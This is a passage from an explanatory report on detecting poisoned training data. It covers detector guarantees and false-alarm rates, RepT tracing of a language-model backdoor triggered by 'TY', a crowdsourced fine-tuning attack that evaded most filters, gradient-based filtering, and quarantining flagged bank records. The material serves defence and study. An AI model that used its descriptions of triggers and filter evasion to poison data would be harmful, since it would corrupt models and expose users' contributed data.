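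Lin and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1) for a reference set of n examples, or about 6% here. The proof assumes that the reference examples come from the same distribution as the clean training data. The limit applies to the average over possible reference sets, so a single set of 100 could easily give 8% by chance. In the experiments, the false alarm rate reached 31.2%. When the reference set had the same imbalance as the data, the rate was much closer to the limit, between 0.5% and 11.6% on two sets of digit images. A set of 100 payments drawn at random from the bank's data would usually contain no frauds, so legitimate payments alone would determine the threshold.

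They also state a guarantee about detection. It says that the detector will catch a poisoned example if the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is the probability the model gives to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. ζ is an upper limit on the example's score, which Lin and colleagues set to the threshold in practice. p̄ is an upper limit on how often the model chooses the attacker's class for noisy copies *without* the trigger, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. The trial model must have learned the backdoor, and noise must always make the attacker's class less likely. The second condition held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned pictures Lin and colleagues checked.

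The published proof doesn't establish this guarantee, because it assumes a score of at most ζ and concludes that the trigger must be at least this large. That shows the detector misses smaller triggers, but not that it catches every larger one. The experimental results are therefore better evidence. The detector found between 52% and 100% of the poisoned pictures in ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, with false alarm rates of 3% to 25%. When an attacker used a weaker trigger and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data, the detection rate fell from 99.7% on balanced data to 46.5% at a ratio of 200.

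### Why most flagged examples are clean

If poisoned examples are rare, even a good detector flags mostly clean ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 90 poisoned examples and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged examples are poisoned, and the detector misses the other ten poisoned examples.

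For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Few detectors in Lin and colleagues' comparison had rates that low, and those that did no longer found much of the poison. A second detector with the same rates would cut the list to 81 poisoned and about 250 clean examples, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Detectors that use the same model's representation will probably make many of the same mistakes.

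Deleting all 5,085 flagged examples removes only about 5% of the data, but it can deepen the dataset's bias and make the next attack easier. A detector with an overall false alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose it wrongly flags 80 of the 200 examples in a rare class. These make up less than 2% of all the false alarms, but deleting them leaves only 120 examples in the class. An attacker who wants a 20% share of that class then needs 30 false examples instead of 50.

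A developer should therefore use the clean reference set to measure false alarms separately for each group, and should choose the detector's settings with similar care. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that most defences for models that predict numbers assume the developer knows the share of poisoned data, and that some defences leave the model worse than no defence would.

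### Filters for language-model data

Most of these detectors look for a group of examples that share a wrong label. Text used to train a language model usually has no labels, and a harmful effect may show up on subjects that never appear in the training data.

Tracing works well if someone has already seen the model misbehave. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes RepT, a method that gives each example a two-part signature. The first part is the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient of the representation at the first token of the answer, which indicates how the representation would have to change to produce that answer. RepT ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad output.

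Li and colleagues tested RepT on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which contained a backdoor triggered by the letters "TY". In each of three language models, at least 99.9% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned. The best of six older methods scored below 10%, compared with 5% by chance. RepT also found examples that taught the model false facts, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. In those tests, 88% to 98% of the top 100 were poisoned. Poison made up 5% to 10% of the data in all these tests, far more than an attacker may need. A backdoor normally produces a bad output only after someone has used the trigger, so RepT is more useful for investigating a backdoor attack than for preventing one.

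Filters can do very badly when there is no bad output to start from. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attack on developers who fine-tune models on user-contributed examples. The attacker submits ordinary mathematics questions, each paired with a request for a question on the same topic. The fine-tuned model then more readily reproduces questions that other people contributed. With 50 such examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of those questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poisoning.

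Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran each of three anomaly detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. They also had a language model judge the quality of each example. Five of these ten filters found no poisoned examples. The best filter by F1 score (0.378) found 39% of them, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language-model judge found 4%. Each poisoned example is harmless and on topic, so its content gives a judge little reason to flag it. Counting repeated phrases might have worked better because the attacker's requests all used the same template, but an attacker could vary the wording.

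Newer filters assess how an example would change the model instead of how it reads. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Gradient* that fine-tuning data can make a model less safe even when no example looks harmful, so filters that check only the content often miss it. They calculate each training example's gradient, which is the change in the model's parameters that training on it would cause. They then compare these gradients with those of a set of unsafe answers and remove the examples that match most closely. To reduce computation, they use only the last four blocks of the network and compress the gradients, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

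They tried the comparison on computer code with security flaws. Fine-tuning on such code can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, even though the examples contain no such answers. The method scored an insecure example higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in one model but only 60.4% in another (chance is 50%). They then used the method to remove 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and trained a small model on the rest. A standard attack that adds a string of characters to harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time on this model, compared with 47.7% for the full dataset and 47.3% when a language-model judge chose what to remove.

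Nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3, so this shows that the filter can reduce accidental harm, but not that it can detect an attack. The filter also needs a reference set of unsafe answers and may miss harms that the set leaves out. It removed examples unevenly, taking out 7.9% of one collection of mathematics problems and 19.4% of another, and a larger share of English examples than of those in other major languages. A developer who uses it should therefore repeat the coverage count afterwards.

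### What to do with flagged examples

Since most flagged examples are probably clean, the bank should quarantine them instead of deleting them. It should keep them out of training but store each one unchanged, along with its score, source and the detector's settings. The bank can then restore genuine records and still have the evidence if there was an attack.

Nobody can read thousands of records closely, so it helps to summarise them. Chen and colleagues suggest showing all the pictures in a suspect cluster as one mosaic, or averaging them into a single image. In their example, a person could see at a glance that a cluster labelled "speed limit" consisted of stop signs with a sticker. For payments, the bank could list the values that are much more common among the flagged records than in the rest of the data. Investigators should read every flagged record from a small group, such as gift-card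 fraud, before the bank removes any of them.

Tracing flagged examples to their sources can reveal an attack that checking each record separately would miss. Suppose one supplier provides 8% of the 100,000 examples, including all 100 poisoned ones. With the same detector as before, about 485 of the 5,085 flagged examples would come from that supplier, compared with about 407 expected from its share of the data. That gap is about four times the typical chance difference, even though about 395 of the 485 are clean. An honest supplier with unusual customers could produce a similar gap, so the bank should also compare the supplier's recent batches with its older ones. A sudden rise in flags in one batch, or among records edited by one account, narrows the search further.

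The bank can then test whether the flagged records matter by training three models: one on all the data, one without the flagged records, and one without an equal number of records chosen at random from the same groups. The last model shows how much of any change comes from having less data. Xiao and Aranguri also used random removals this way when they traced the harmful behaviour of OLMo 2. Because results vary between runs, the bank should train each version several times and compare error rates for each group on the clean reference set. It should also add suspected triggers to ordinary payments and compare the three models' responses.

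If removing the flagged records changes the model's behaviour much more than removing random ones, the bank has good reason to keep them out and recheck everything else from the same source. The ten poisoned examples that the detector missed may still be enough for the attack to work, so the bank has to test the retrained model as carefully as the old one. If removing the flagged records has no more effect than removing random ones, they may be harmless, or the tests may not include the right trigger. The bank could then restore the records from common groups whose source it trusts and quarantine the others until someone has checked them. For gift-card fraud, it would need to replace any record it removes with a verified case from another source, or the model will have fewer than 14 cases to learn from.
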